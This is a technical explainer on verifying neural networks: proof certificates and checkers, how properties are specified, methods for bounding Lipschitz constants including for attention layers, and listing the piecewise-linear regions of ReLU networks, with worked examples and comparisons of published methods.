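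The format only allows conditions on specific inputs and has no "for every", so a user can't directly ask whether some patch fools a classifier on every picture. It also doesn't define what each network operation computes, because ONNX has no formal definition of its operations. Roy and colleagues instead specify what such a definition would have to provide. They used Agda, a program for writing and checking proofs, to check their standard for consistency.

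### Checking the verifier

If a verifier reports a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network once. A report that the property holds is harder to trust, because it may result from a bug. Verifiers are large programs optimised for speed, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes proving a mature one correct as close to infeasible. Instead, the verifier can output a proof that a much smaller program can check.

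For linear inequalities, such a proof can be very simple. Farkas' lemma, a theorem from linear algebra, implies that if a list of linear inequalities has no solution, we can multiply them by suitable non-negative numbers and add them up to get a contradiction. To prove that |x| is at most 1 on [−1, 1], the verifier assumes the opposite and has three inequalities:

- h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2
- h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2
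- h₁ + h₂ > 1

The proof is the list of multipliers 1, 1, 1. The first two inequalities add up to h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, which contradicts the third. The checker has to confirm that the multipliers aren't negative, that the sum is a contradiction, and that the first two inequalities hold for ReLU on this domain. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. If the verifier used case splits, the proof is a tree with one such list at the end of each branch, and the checker must also confirm that the branches cover every case.

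Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, produces proofs of this kind. However, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses rounded arithmetic, so the checker may make mistakes. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes a more reliable replacement, written in a language that let its developers both run the checker and prove it correct. The paper calls this the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

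*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) avoids rounding by storing the multipliers as exact fractions. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time to check one list of multipliers grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero entries in the inequalities and the length of the fractions. Each step is therefore quick to check, but a proof may have a huge number of steps. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) shortens proofs by removing facts that the verifier derived but didn't need. Its best method makes proofs 37% to 82% smaller and reduces checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification takes 7% to 20% longer.

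Proving limits on the output is co-NP-complete, so unless NP equals co-NP, some true limits have no short proof in any format that a computer can check quickly, even with better compression. The competition doesn't yet require proofs, so anyone who relies on the winner's 1,982 positive answers has to trust its code. Ladner and colleagues name requiring proofs as a long-term goal.

### Who writes the property?

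A verifier can only prove a property that someone specifies. For some networks, engineers know which properties to specify. The competition includes networks that predict solutions to an optimisation problem about power flow in a grid. Some of their properties follow from physics, such as the rule that the power entering a junction must equal the power leaving it. For a network that predicts how long an aircraft part will last, engineers specified the range in which the prediction should lie for given sensor readings.

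No formula defines what a picture shows, so researchers start from examples. They take a picture that a person has labelled "cat" and check whether the network's label changes anywhere in a small box around it, which is the set of pictures whose pixel values each differ only slightly from the original's. A proof that the label doesn't change applies only to pictures in that box, not to other pictures of cats.

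The safeNLP set applies this idea to harmful medical advice. Its designers took sentences from two existing datasets, one of medical queries written by people and one about users asking whether they are talking to a robot. They generated variants of each sentence with the same meaning and used a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers. The property is that a small network assigns the same class to every point in the smallest box containing all of a sentence's variants.

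This property has an exact formula, but it differs from "the chatbot is harmless". People judge which class the original sentence belongs to. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and many points inside it correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample may not be anything a user could type. The proof covers a classifier with about 4,000 weights, but not the much larger language model that produces the 30 numbers.

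Another approach is to use a second network to evaluate the output of the first. One set in the competition contains networks that generate pictures of a car at a requested distance, and the property is that another network's estimate of the distance is close to the requested one. A proof shows that the two networks agree, but both may be wrong about how far away the car appears. Similarly, we could use a verifier to prove that a language model never writes text that a classifier gives a high harm score. This property would be precise, but even with a proof, the model could still write harmful text that the classifier wrongly gives a low score.

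"Harmless" has no exact formula of this kind because harm depends on more than the network's inputs and outputs. The same description of a poison may help a doctor treat a patient and help someone else kill. If both send the same question, the network's inputs and outputs are identical, so no condition on them can separate the two cases. A formula could either allow the answer for everyone or forbid it for everyone, and people would have to decide which before running the verifier.

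## How can one bound how fast a network's output changes?

People who want a smooth network usually want small changes in the input to cause only small changes in the output. A bound L on the network's Lipschitz constant makes this precise by guaranteeing that if two inputs are a distance r apart, their outputs differ by at most L·r. A function with such a bound has no jumps and is nowhere steeper than L, but it can still have kinks, as |x| does at zero.

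With a Lipschitz bound, a finite number of tests can also prove a limit on a network's output over a whole range of inputs. Suppose we run N(x) = ReLU(x) + c·ReLU(−x) with c = 1 on 201 evenly spaced inputs from −1 to 1, and no output exceeds 1. Every other input in that range is within 0.005 of a tested one. If the Lipschitz constant is known to be at most 1, N can't exceed 1.005 anywhere in the range. A bound of 2 gives a limit of 1.01, and a bound of 1,000 gives a limit of 6, so a loose bound requires many more tests to prove the same limit.

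*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops et al., 2024) uses this idea to prove that a controller reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state, with probability at least p. The proof is a second network, V, which must be at most 1 at every starting state, at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state, and must fall on average with each step towards the goal. If a positive quantity falls on average, the probability that it ever rises from 1 to 1/(1 − p) is at most 1 − p. The verifier checks these conditions on a grid and uses Lipschitz constants to cover the states in between. For p = 99.9999%, V has to rise from 1 to a million, so it is very steep and the grid must be very fine. The paper therefore restates the conditions for the logarithm of V, which rises by only about 14. This makes it possible to prove probabilities as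 high as 99.9999%.

### Which inputs, and which distance?

A global Lipschitz constant applies to all inputs, while a local one applies only within a stated region but may be much smaller. With c = 3, for example, N has a global constant of 3 but a local constant of 1 between x = 1 and x = 2.

The constant also depends on how we measure distance. For example, a function that adds up the 784 pixel values of a small picture has a constant of 28 (√784) for Euclidean distance. The constant is 1 if distance means the sum of the absolute changes in all pixels, and 784 if it means the largest absolute change in any pixel. Bounds for different distances are therefore not directly comparable.

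### Multiplying the layers' norms

The method that needs the least computation is to multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 2 and the next by at most 3, together they stretch them by at most 6. The Euclidean constant of an affine layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix lengthens any vector. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists the constants of common activation functions: 1 for ReLU, ¼ for sigmoid, ½ for softmax and about 1.13 for GELU. Some earlier papers had used 1 for sigmoid and softmax, which gives valid but looser bounds.

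For N with c = 1, the first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), whose length is √2 times |x|, so the layer's norm is √2. The output layer adds its two inputs. It turns the pair (1, 1), of length √2, into 2, so its norm is also √2. Multiplying the norms gives a bound of 2, but the true constant is 1. The bound is too large because the output layer stretches its input most when both nodes rise together, and the first layer never makes them do so.

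The bound also depends on how the weights are scaled. Since ReLU(10x) = 10·ReLU(x), we can multiply the first node's input weight by 10 and divide its output weight by 10 without changing N. This raises the product of norms from 2 to 10.1. A weighted norm that divides the first node's changes by 10 brings the product back to 2. Badings and colleagues get much tighter global bounds with weighted norms than with standard norms.

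Many networks add a block's input to its output. If the block has Lipschitz constant L, the sum has a constant of at most 1 + L. Luo and colleagues prove a more general result for networks with branches, where multiplying the constants along each path from input to output and adding the products gives a bound. For 24 such blocks in a row, each with a constant of 1, the bound is 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

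### Semidefinite programming

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced LipSDP, which considers the layers together. It compares two runs of the network. If the input to a ReLU changes by a, its output changes by some amount b between 0 and a, because a line through two points on ReLU's graph has a slope between 0 and 1. One inequality expresses this:

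b(a − b) ≥ 0.

Suppose x changes by δ. The inputs to the two nodes of N then change by δ and −δ. If their outputs change by p and q, we have p(δ − p) ≥ 0 and q(−δ − q) ≥ 0. With c = 1, N changes by p + q, and multiplying out shows that

δ² − (p + q)² = (δ − p + q)² + 2p(δ − p) + 2q(−δ − q).

No term on the right can be negative, so p + q is never larger in size than δ. This proves that the Lipschitz constant is at most 1, which is its exact value.

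For a larger network, a program looks for a similar identity. Let Δx and Δy be the changes in the whole input and output. The program chooses a multiplier tᵢ ≥ 0 for each ReLU and the smallest ρ such that

ρ·|Δx|² − |Δy|² − Σ 2tᵢbᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

is never negative for any Δx and any values of the bᵢ. The Lipschitz constant is then at most √ρ. This is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues, and standard solvers can handle it if the matrix isn't too large.

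LipSDP does worse for c = −1. N then changes by p − q, and the values p = δ and q = −δ satisfy both inequalities, so the method can't prove a bound below 2. The true constant is 1, because N(x) = x. LipSDP doesn't use the constants that nodes add to their inputs, so its bound must also hold for ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x), which differs from N only in those constants and has slope 2 between −1 and 1.

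The same example casts doubt on one piece of evidence for LipSDP's accuracy. Fazlyab and colleagues compare their bounds for trained digit classifiers with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they treat as a lower bound on the true constant. Because the two values are close, they conclude that LipSDP is nearly exact. But for N with c = −1, the product of the matrices is 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 2, which is more than the true constant, so the norm of the product isn't a valid lower bound for every ReLU network.

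The most detailed version of LipSDP also relies on a false assumption. It adds constraints on pairs of nodes, assuming that the difference between two nodes' output changes lies between 0 and the difference between their input changes. Suppose one ReLU's input rises from −1 to 0 and another's from 0 to ½. The input changes differ by ½, but the outputs change by 0 and ½, so their difference is −½, which is outside that range. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) keeps only the constraints on single nodes, citing published counterexamples to the version with pairs.

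With one multiplier per node, LipSDP took about 12 minutes for a single hidden layer of 3,000 nodes. It took about as long for 500 layers of 100 nodes, but Fazlyab and colleagues first split that network into five-layer parts and then multiplied the parts' bounds. This loses accuracy wherever two parts meet.

Later methods avoid much of this loss. Each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so most entries in the large matrix are zero. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this to replace the large matrix condition with an equivalent set of smaller ones. A 2024 method called ECLipsE instead works through the layers one at a time, so the computation grows only in proportion to depth. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE's bounds are nearly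 as tight as LipSDP's in experiments, and another method, EP-LipSDP, keeps LipSDP's best bound by restating the problem in terms of eigenvalues.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, extend ECLipsE to local bounds on a ball of radius r around a chosen input:

1. Run the network on the centre of the ball to get each node's input there.
2. For each node in the current layer, use the results from earlier layers to bound how fast its input can change. If the bound is K, its input stays within r·K of its value at the centre.
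3. Use this range to narrow the node's possible slopes. A ReLU whose input is always positive has slope 1, and one whose input is always negative has slope 0.
4. Solve a small semidefinite program for the layer and pass the result on to the next.

For N with c = −1 and inputs between 1 and 3, step 3 fixes both slopes, and the bound drops from 2 to the exact value, 1. Xu and Sivaranjani report that their bounds approach the network's actual steepness at the centre as the ball shrinks. A faster variant replaces the semidefinite programs with explicit formulas and gives somewhat looser bounds.

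Such methods don't usually show how far a bound is from the true value. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) adds a test that can confirm that a local bound is exact. The semidefinite programs are too large to solve for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so the method first constructs a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input.

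### Bounding the slopes directly

Another approach bounds the derivative. For a network with several inputs and outputs, the derivative is the Jacobian, a table of the slope of each output with respect to each input. A ReLU network has no Jacobian at a kink, but its Clarke generalised Jacobian is still defined there. This is the set of limits of the Jacobians at nearby points without a kink, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For N at x = 0, the set consists of all slopes from −c to 1.

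Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, prove that the local Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm of any generalised Jacobian in the region. They state this for any open region, but the region should also be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the region were two separate intervals, the function could be flat on both and rise in the gap between them, so its Lipschitz constant would be positive even though its Jacobian is zero throughout the region.

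The chain rule gives the slope of N as

s₁ − c·s₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the two ReLUs. Each slope is between 0 and 1, so for c = 1 the result is between −1 and 1, which gives the exact constant. For c = −1, it is between 0 and 2, which again gives a bound of 2. In a deeper network, a program called FastLip carries such intervals through the chain rule layer by layer, after ordinary bound propagation has fixed the slopes of as many ReLUs as possible.

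Jordan and Dimakis's method, LipMIP, is exact for almost every choice of weights. It extends the mixed-integer encoding of a network, in which each ReLU has a variable that is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. LipMIP also encodes the chain rule, using the same variables as the ReLUs' slopes. A solver then maximises the size of the resulting Jacobian. This can take exponential time, but stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound.

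The exceptions are networks like N, in which more ReLUs switch at one point than the number of inputs allows by chance. At x = 0, LipMIP can set both slopes to 1, so for c = −1 it returns 2, although the true constant is 1. A tiny change in the weights can make 2 the correct answer. For any small positive η, the network ReLU(x + η) − ReLU(η − x) has slope 2 between −η and η, so its true constant is 2.

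Jordan and Dimakis compared several methods on networks with 60 or 70 ReLUs. Some distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, and their region is a small box around a picture. The others use artificial data with ten inputs, and their region is the whole unit cube. The table shows average times and errors relative to the exact constant.

| Method | Guarantee | Digits: time | Digits: error | Artificial data: time | Artificial data: error |
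| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product of norms | upper bound | under 0.001 s | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% |
| LipSDP | upper bound | 21 s | +114% | 2.7 s | +39% |
| FastLip | upper bound | 0.002 s | +63% | 0.001 s | +388% |
| LipMIP without whole-number conditions | upper bound | 0.2 s | +39% | 0.03 s | +362% |
| LipMIP | exact | 69 s | 0% | 39 s | 0% |
| Largest slope at random inputs | lower bound | 0.3 s | −42% | 0.3 s | −33% |

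FastLip did well on the small boxes, where it could determine many slopes, but badly on the whole cube. LipSDP gave the tightest inexact upper bounds on the cube. Its results aren't strictly comparable with the others, because it computes a global bound for Euclidean distance, while the exact values are local and use a different distance. Random sampling underestimated the true steepness by a third or more, even in these tiny networks.

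In a further experiment, the approximate methods became less accurate as training went on. The exact values also showed that, surprisingly, a standard penalty on large weights increased the Lipschitz constant compared with no penalty. Training on deliberately disturbed inputs reduced it most.

### Monotonicity

The same intervals can be used to prove that an output never falls as an input rises, by showing that the slope is never negative. For N, the lowest value of s₁ − c·s₂ is 0 if c ≤ 0 and −c otherwise, so this method proves monotonicity exactly when N is monotone. It succeeds for c = −1 even though its upper bound on the slope is too high.

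Interval bounds on the slope can be too loose to prove that a function never decreases. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, but the interval for its slope is [−1, 1] because the method treats the two ReLUs as independent. Splitting the domain at 0 and 1 makes each ReLU's slope constant on each part, which completes the proof.

Ignoring the kinks is safe here because a ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant. Without one, a function can decrease even if its slope is non-negative almost everywhere. For example, the Cantor function turned upside down has slope zero almost everywhere, yet it falls from 1 to 0.

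### Second derivatives

A limit on the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes, rules out the kinks that a limit on steepness allows. It therefore requires a smooth activation function, such as softplus, ln(1 + eˣ). A sharper version is ln(1 + eᵏˣ)/k, which approaches ReLU as k grows. If we replace both ReLUs in N with this version, the second derivative is largest in size at 0, where it equals (1 + c)·k/4, so the size of N's kink, 1 + c, measures how sharply the smooth version bends. When c = −1, the two curves cancel and the second derivative is zero everywhere.

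For deeper networks, a program can again work layer by layer. If f and g have slopes of size at most L_f and L_g, and second derivatives of size at most M_f and M_g, then the chain rule bounds the second derivative of g(f(x)) by

M_g·L_f² + L_g·M_f.

With several inputs, a table of second derivatives called the Hessian takes the place of the single number.

These bounds are useful for networks that solve differential equations. Suppose we train a smooth network u to solve u′ = u between 0 and 1 with u(0) = 1, whose exact solution is eˣ. Training makes the residual u′ − u small at chosen points, but a proof has to cover the points in between. If u′ and u″ are both at most 3 in size, the residual changes at a rate of at most 6. If the residual is also at most 0.001 in size at points spaced 0.001 apart, it is at most 0.001 + 6·0.0005 = 0.004 everywhere. A standard argument then shows that u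 differs from eˣ by at most 0.004·(eˣ − 1), which is less than 0.007. A ReLU network has no such bound on how fast the residual changes, because its slope can change abruptly.

### Attention

Hyunjik Kim, George Papamakarios and Andriy Mnih proved in 2021 that a transformer's standard attention layers have no finite global Lipschitz constant, even though they are smooth. An attention layer represents each word as a vector and scores each pair of words by multiplying their vectors. Softmax turns these scores into shares, and the output for each word is an average of all the words' vectors, weighted by the shares.

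Consider two words, each represented by a single number, and set all of the layer's weights to 1. If the numbers are 0 and t, both of the first word's scores are 0, so its output is t/2. Now raise the first number slightly from 0. Its score with the second word rises t times as fast, which shifts attention towards that word, and the shift matters more the further apart the two numbers are. The slope of the first output is

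½ + t²/4.

At t = 10 it is 25.5, and at t = 100 it is 2,500.5. No constant covers every t.

Within a bounded region, the constant is finite. Luo and colleagues collect three bounds from other researchers, which give very different results for this example at t = 10:

- A bound by Hu and colleagues (2024) grows roughly with the square of the number of words and the square of the input's size. For a tiny region around this input, it gives about 1,200.
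- A bound by Castin and colleagues (2024) grows only with the square root of the number of words. It gives about 520, but for every input within a distance of 10 from zero.
- Yudin and colleagues (2025) also take the actual attention shares into account. Their formula gives about 101 at this input, four times the true slope.

The last bound includes the steepness of softmax at the current scores. This steepness is at most ½, and it reaches ½ here because attention is evenly split. It is close to zero when nearly all the attention goes to one word. A verifier that uses the formula on a region still has to find the formula's largest value there.

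Many transformers normalise each word's vector before attention, which limits its size. If the constant ε in the normalisation is positive, each attention layer receives bounded inputs and the whole network has a finite global Lipschitz constant. But the layers' bounds multiply, so 12 layers with a bound of 1,000 each would give a bound of 10³⁶, which is too large to be useful.

### Building the bound into the network

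Instead of bounding a finished network, engineers can choose an architecture for which the product of norms is at most 1 whatever the training data. One way is to use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Luo and colleagues describe several methods for keeping matrices orthogonal during training. The Cayley transform starts from any matrix B that changes sign when its rows and columns are swapped, and computes

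(I + ½B)(I − ½B)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. The result is always orthogonal, so training can adjust B freely. Björck's method instead moves an existing matrix step by step towards the nearest orthogonal one. For a single weight of 0.8, the first two steps give 0.944 and about 0.995. If the program stops early, the matrix is only nearly orthogonal, so a proof has to use its actual norm.

Requiring a Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't by itself reduce a classifier's accuracy, because dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant L gives a network with a constant of at most 1 and the same labels. But the division shrinks the gaps between the scores, which determine how much disturbance the classifier can provably withstand. Fazlyab and colleagues show that no disturbance of Euclidean length less than r can change the label if the highest score exceeds every other by at least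 √2·L·r. It is hard to get large gaps and a small L together.

Their experiments give some idea of how lowering the Lipschitz constant affects accuracy. Digit classifiers with one hidden layer had lower Lipschitz bounds after two kinds of robust training than after ordinary training, and still reached at least 95% accuracy. But when Fazlyab and colleagues trained networks with 50 hidden nodes to resist larger and larger disturbances, accuracy eventually dropped sharply at the same settings where the Lipschitz constant dropped. The training didn't restrict the weights, so the experiment doesn't isolate how a built-in constraint would affect accuracy.

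A built-in constraint may also exclude functions that are no steeper than it allows. If a network has one input, one hidden layer of ReLUs and layer norms of at most 1, its largest and smallest slopes can differ by at most 1. Such a network can't compute |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but needs slopes of −1 and 1. The closest it can get with equally steep slopes on both sides is |x|/2.

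Changing the activation function removes this obstacle. The MaxMin activation takes two numbers and returns the larger followed by the smaller, which never increases the distance between two pairs. If the first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, MaxMin returns |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. The output layer multiplies these by 1/√2 and −1/√2 and adds them, which gives |x|. Both layers have norm 1, so the product of norms gives the exact bound of 1. Another option is to keep ReLU and replace the product of norms with LipSDP's condition, which also gives a bound of 1 for |x|. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* starts from this condition because it gives tighter estimates than the product of norms.

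Engineers can build in monotonicity too. If every weight other than the biases is non-negative and every activation function is increasing, the output can't fall when an input rises. With ReLU, however, such a network is also convex, so it can't compute a function that rises and then levels off. Adding nodes that compute min(0, x) makes such functions possible. For example, 1 + min(0, x − 1) rises with x until it reaches 1 and then stays there.

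A Lipschitz bound can be used to make a network monotone without restricting the signs of its weights. If the output of g changes by at most L times the change in x, then g(x) + L·x never decreases as x increases. For N with c = 1 and L = 1, the sum is |x| + x, which is 0 for negative x and 2x for positive x. With several inputs, adding the term only for selected inputs makes the output monotone in those inputs and still lets it rise or fall in the others.

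Requiring a network to be convex makes its Lipschitz constant easier to compute. When distance is measured by the largest change in any single input, Froese and colleagues give an algorithm for convex networks that is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs.

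## Can the weights be rewritten as a formula or a program?

Every ReLU network equals a finite list of regions, each with its own affine formula. For N(x) = ReLU(x) + c·ReLU(−x), the list has two entries:

| Region | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| x ≤ 0 | N(x) = −cx |
| x ≥ 0 | N(x) = x |

As a program, this is "if x ≥ 0, return x; otherwise, return −cx". The list makes several earlier questions easy to answer. For example, when c = −1, the slopes in the list give N's true Lipschitz constant of 1, whereas LipSDP and LipMIP both gave 2.

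A list also turns a limit on the output into a finite number of checks. On a bounded region with flat sides, an affine function takes its largest and smallest values at corners, so we only need to run the network there. Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur, in *SyReNN*, give the example

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

for x between −1 and 2. Its pieces meet at 0 and 1, and its values at −1, 0, 1 and 2 are −1, 0, −1 and −1. These four values prove that f stays between −1 and 0 on the whole interval.

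Each entry of the list takes little computation to find, but the number of entries can be a problem. To find one, we run the network on some input, note which ReLUs are positive, and replace those with multiplication by 1 and the others with multiplication by 0. This leaves a chain of affine maps, which multiply out to a single formula. For N at x = −2, only the second ReLU is positive, so the slope is 1·0·1 + c·1·(−1) = −c. The formula holds as long as no ReLU's input changes sign. So if no ReLU's input is exactly zero, one run is enough to prove that the network is smooth in some neighbourhood of the chosen input.

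### Following a straight line

One way to keep the list short is to consider only the inputs on a line. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, present an algorithm for this called ExactLine. They illustrate it with an invented network that takes a person's age and income, in thousands of dollars, and returns a loan-approval score and an extra charge:

- score = ReLU(−1.7·age + income + 3)
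- charge = ReLU(2·age − 1.3·income + 3)

Suppose someone's income rises steadily from $30,000 at age 20 to $50,000 at age 30. The input to the first ReLU rises from −1 to 2, crossing zero a third of the way along. The input to the second falls from 4 to −2, crossing zero two thirds of the way along. In general, a quantity that changes steadily from q to r crosses zero at the fraction q/(q − r) of the way. The two crossings divide the line into three pieces. The score is zero until 23 years and four months, and the charge is zero from 26 years and eight months onward.

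In a deeper network, ExactLine first cuts the line wherever a ReLU in the first layer switches. On each piece, the inputs to the second layer are affine, so the same calculation finds the next cuts. Some ReLUs add no cuts. In ReLU(4·ReLU(−3x − 1) + 2), for example, the inner ReLU switches at x = −1/3, but the outer one never switches because its input is always at least 2. The list therefore has only two entries, −12x − 2 for x ≤ −1/3 and the constant 2 for x > −1/3.

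With h layers of n ReLUs each, the number of linear pieces along a line grows at most like nʰ. But most ReLUs never switch along a given line, and Sotoudeh and Thakur report that ExactLine often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 nodes.

Sotoudeh and Thakur applied ExactLine to one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Given the position, heading and speed of another aircraft, the network returns one of five instructions: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Along a line of inputs where the other aircraft approaches head-on from varying distances, they found a stretch of "strong left" inside a range that was otherwise "weak left". A plot from sampled inputs missed this stretch. They also found that when the other aircraft is at certain positions behind the plane and to its left, the network advises a weak left turn towards it.

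Exact lists can also correct numerical estimates. A method called integrated gradients measures how much each pixel contributed to a classification by averaging slopes along the line from a black picture to the real one. Programs had approximated this average from sampled points. The slope is constant on each piece in an exact list, so a finite sum gives the true average. For three networks that classify small colour pictures, Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the usual approximation had relative errors of 25% to 45%.

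### Flat slices

SyReNN extends the method to flat, two-dimensional slices of the input space. It starts with a polygon and computes each ReLU's input at the polygon's corners. If some corners give a positive value and others a negative one, it cuts the polygon along the line where the value is zero. After the last layer, a single affine formula describes the network on each polygon.

For the ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLUs, Sotoudeh and colleagues fixed the other aircraft's heading and both speeds and varied its position. In each of eight such slices, SyReNN found between 30,769 and 38,965 pieces in 0.09 to 0.12 seconds. DeepPoly, which uses linear bounds, took 25 to 28 seconds with a coarse division of each slice and left most of the interesting area undecided. With a fine division, it took 390 to 437 seconds and gave only approximate borders between the instructions.

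SyReNN is fast in large part because it stores polygons as lists of corners. Describing them by inequalities instead would require solving an optimisation problem to check whether a region exists. When Sotoudeh and colleagues tried this, finding a single region took over 0.3 seconds, longer than SyReNN took to find 30,000.

The method also works on slices through much larger input spaces. SyReNN was run on a network with 1,810 nodes that classifies small colour pictures. Using a graphics processor, it took 4.7 seconds to find all 1,523,301 pieces in a triangle whose corners were three pictures. The triangle is a tiny part of the 3,072-dimensional input space, and the result doesn't prove anything about pictures outside it.

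For a network with only two inputs, a slice can cover every input of interest. In *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) consider a controller that keeps a pendulum upright using only its angle and speed as inputs. The list gives every state the pendulum can be in one step later, and repeating the calculation covers several steps. In tests on three controllers, they checked more steps than an SMT-based verifier could in the same time and found that one violated its safety property.

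#### Repairing a network from its list

Sotoudeh and colleagues also use lists to correct faulty networks. They give the network two copies of its weights. One copy determines which ReLUs are on, and the other determines the values they pass on. Changing only the second copy doesn't move the borders of the regions, and if the changes are confined to one layer, the output depends linearly on those changes.

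For example, adding fog to a picture of a digit moves it along a line in the input space. Correcting a classifier at the ends of the pieces on that line is enough to make it correct at every level of fog. Finding the correction is a linear programming problem, so standard solvers can handle it.

However, the repair can make the network discontinuous. Suppose the copy that controls the switch still computes x, while the repaired copy computes x + 0.1. The node then outputs x + 0.1 for positive x and 0 for negative x, so it jumps by 0.1 at x = 0. An ordinary ReLU network is continuous whatever its weights are, but a network repaired this way needs a separate proof of continuity.

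### Why the full list explodes

With one layer of n ReLUs and d inputs, the largest possible number of regions is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n.

With two inputs, each ReLU switches along a line in the plane. The first line makes two regions. A second line can cross it and split both, making four. A third can cross the other two at separate points, which divide it into three parts. Each part splits one region, making seven. In general, the n-th line adds at most n regions. With more inputs, each new border adds one region for every part the earlier borders divide it into, and counting those parts is the same problem with one dimension fewer. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) proves a similar counting rule for deep networks, whose borders bend.

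For 20 ReLUs and two inputs, the formula gives 1 + 20 + 190 = 211. For 100 ReLUs and ten inputs, it gives about 1.9 × 10¹³. The larger network has 1,201 weights, but writing down its affine formulas would take more than 200 trillion numbers.

Trained networks have fewer regions than the maximum, but they still have very many. In *AffineLens*, Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on random data and listed every region in the box where each input lies between −1 and 1. The table compares their counts with the formula's maximum.

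| Inputs | 16 ReLUs: found | Maximum | 32 ReLUs: found | Maximum | 64 ReLUs: found | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 43 | 137 | 218 | 529 | 742 | 2,081 |
| 3 | 318 | 697 | 1,864 | 5,489 | 15,800 | 43,745 |
| 4 | 852 | 2,517 | 10,663 | 41,449 | 188,312 | 679,121 |
| 5 | 2,684 | 6,885 | 62,027 | 242,825 | 2,149,855 | 8,303,633 |

The counts are between about a quarter and a half of the maximum, partly because some borders cross outside the box. For a fixed number of ReLUs, each additional input makes the count several times larger.

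In a deeper network, each layer can split every region from the layer before, so the number of regions in the whole network is at most the product of the layers' maxima. For four layers of 32 ReLUs and four inputs, that product is about 3 × 10¹⁸. Wei and colleagues found far fewer regions, 2,294,901, in a trained network of this kind, but that is still too many for anyone to read.

Stargalla and colleagues proved that even counting the regions is #P-hard, so no algorithm is likely to avoid the problem in general. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) therefore lists only the regions that meet a chosen bounded domain. Some networks, such as transformers that contain softmax and GELU, have no finite list of affine pieces because those functions are curved.

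### Longer lists and partial lists

Newer tools can compute much longer lists. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts in one region, crosses each of its borders into a neighbouring region, and continues until it finds no new ones. It then repeats the search inside each region for the next layer. These searches are independent, so many processors can share the work. The program listed 6.3 million regions of a network with eight inputs in under 16 minutes, while two other tools did not finish within the one-hour limit.

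Like LipMIP, many such tools assume that the weights contain no coincidences such as the one in N, where both ReLUs switch at x = 0. A program that tries to cross that border by flipping one ReLU at a time would search for a region where both ReLUs are positive or neither is. No such region has positive length, so the program could miss half of N's domain. Hyperlyve avoids this by simultaneously flipping all the ReLUs that share a border.

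Yarbrough and colleagues need this feature because they use networks to prove that physical systems settle down. The proof is a function V that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and never rises as the system moves. N with c = 1 is a simple example. Suppose x changes at the rate −x, so it drifts towards 0. Then V(x) = |x| changes at the rate 1·(−x) when x is positive and (−1)·(−x) when x is negative, both of which are negative. A ReLU network that is zero at the resting point and positive all around it must have a kink there, so borders meet at that point.

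Yarbrough and colleagues prove that their method finds every region. However, the published algorithm discards a region if the largest ball that fits inside it has a radius below a small tolerance. It can therefore miss very thin regions and any kinks or steep slopes inside them. The theorem holds only if the tolerance is zero and the arithmetic is exact.

A complete list is often unnecessary. *Just-in-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that keeps upper and lower bounds on the network and splits a region only when a question requires it. For N with c = 1, splitting at x = 0 proves that N(x) is at most 1 on [−1, 1]. The same split makes both entries of the list exact. The method closely resembles branch and bound, except that the program keeps the partial list for later questions. If it runs out of time, it returns "unknown".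 Duan and colleagues have tested only a small prototype.

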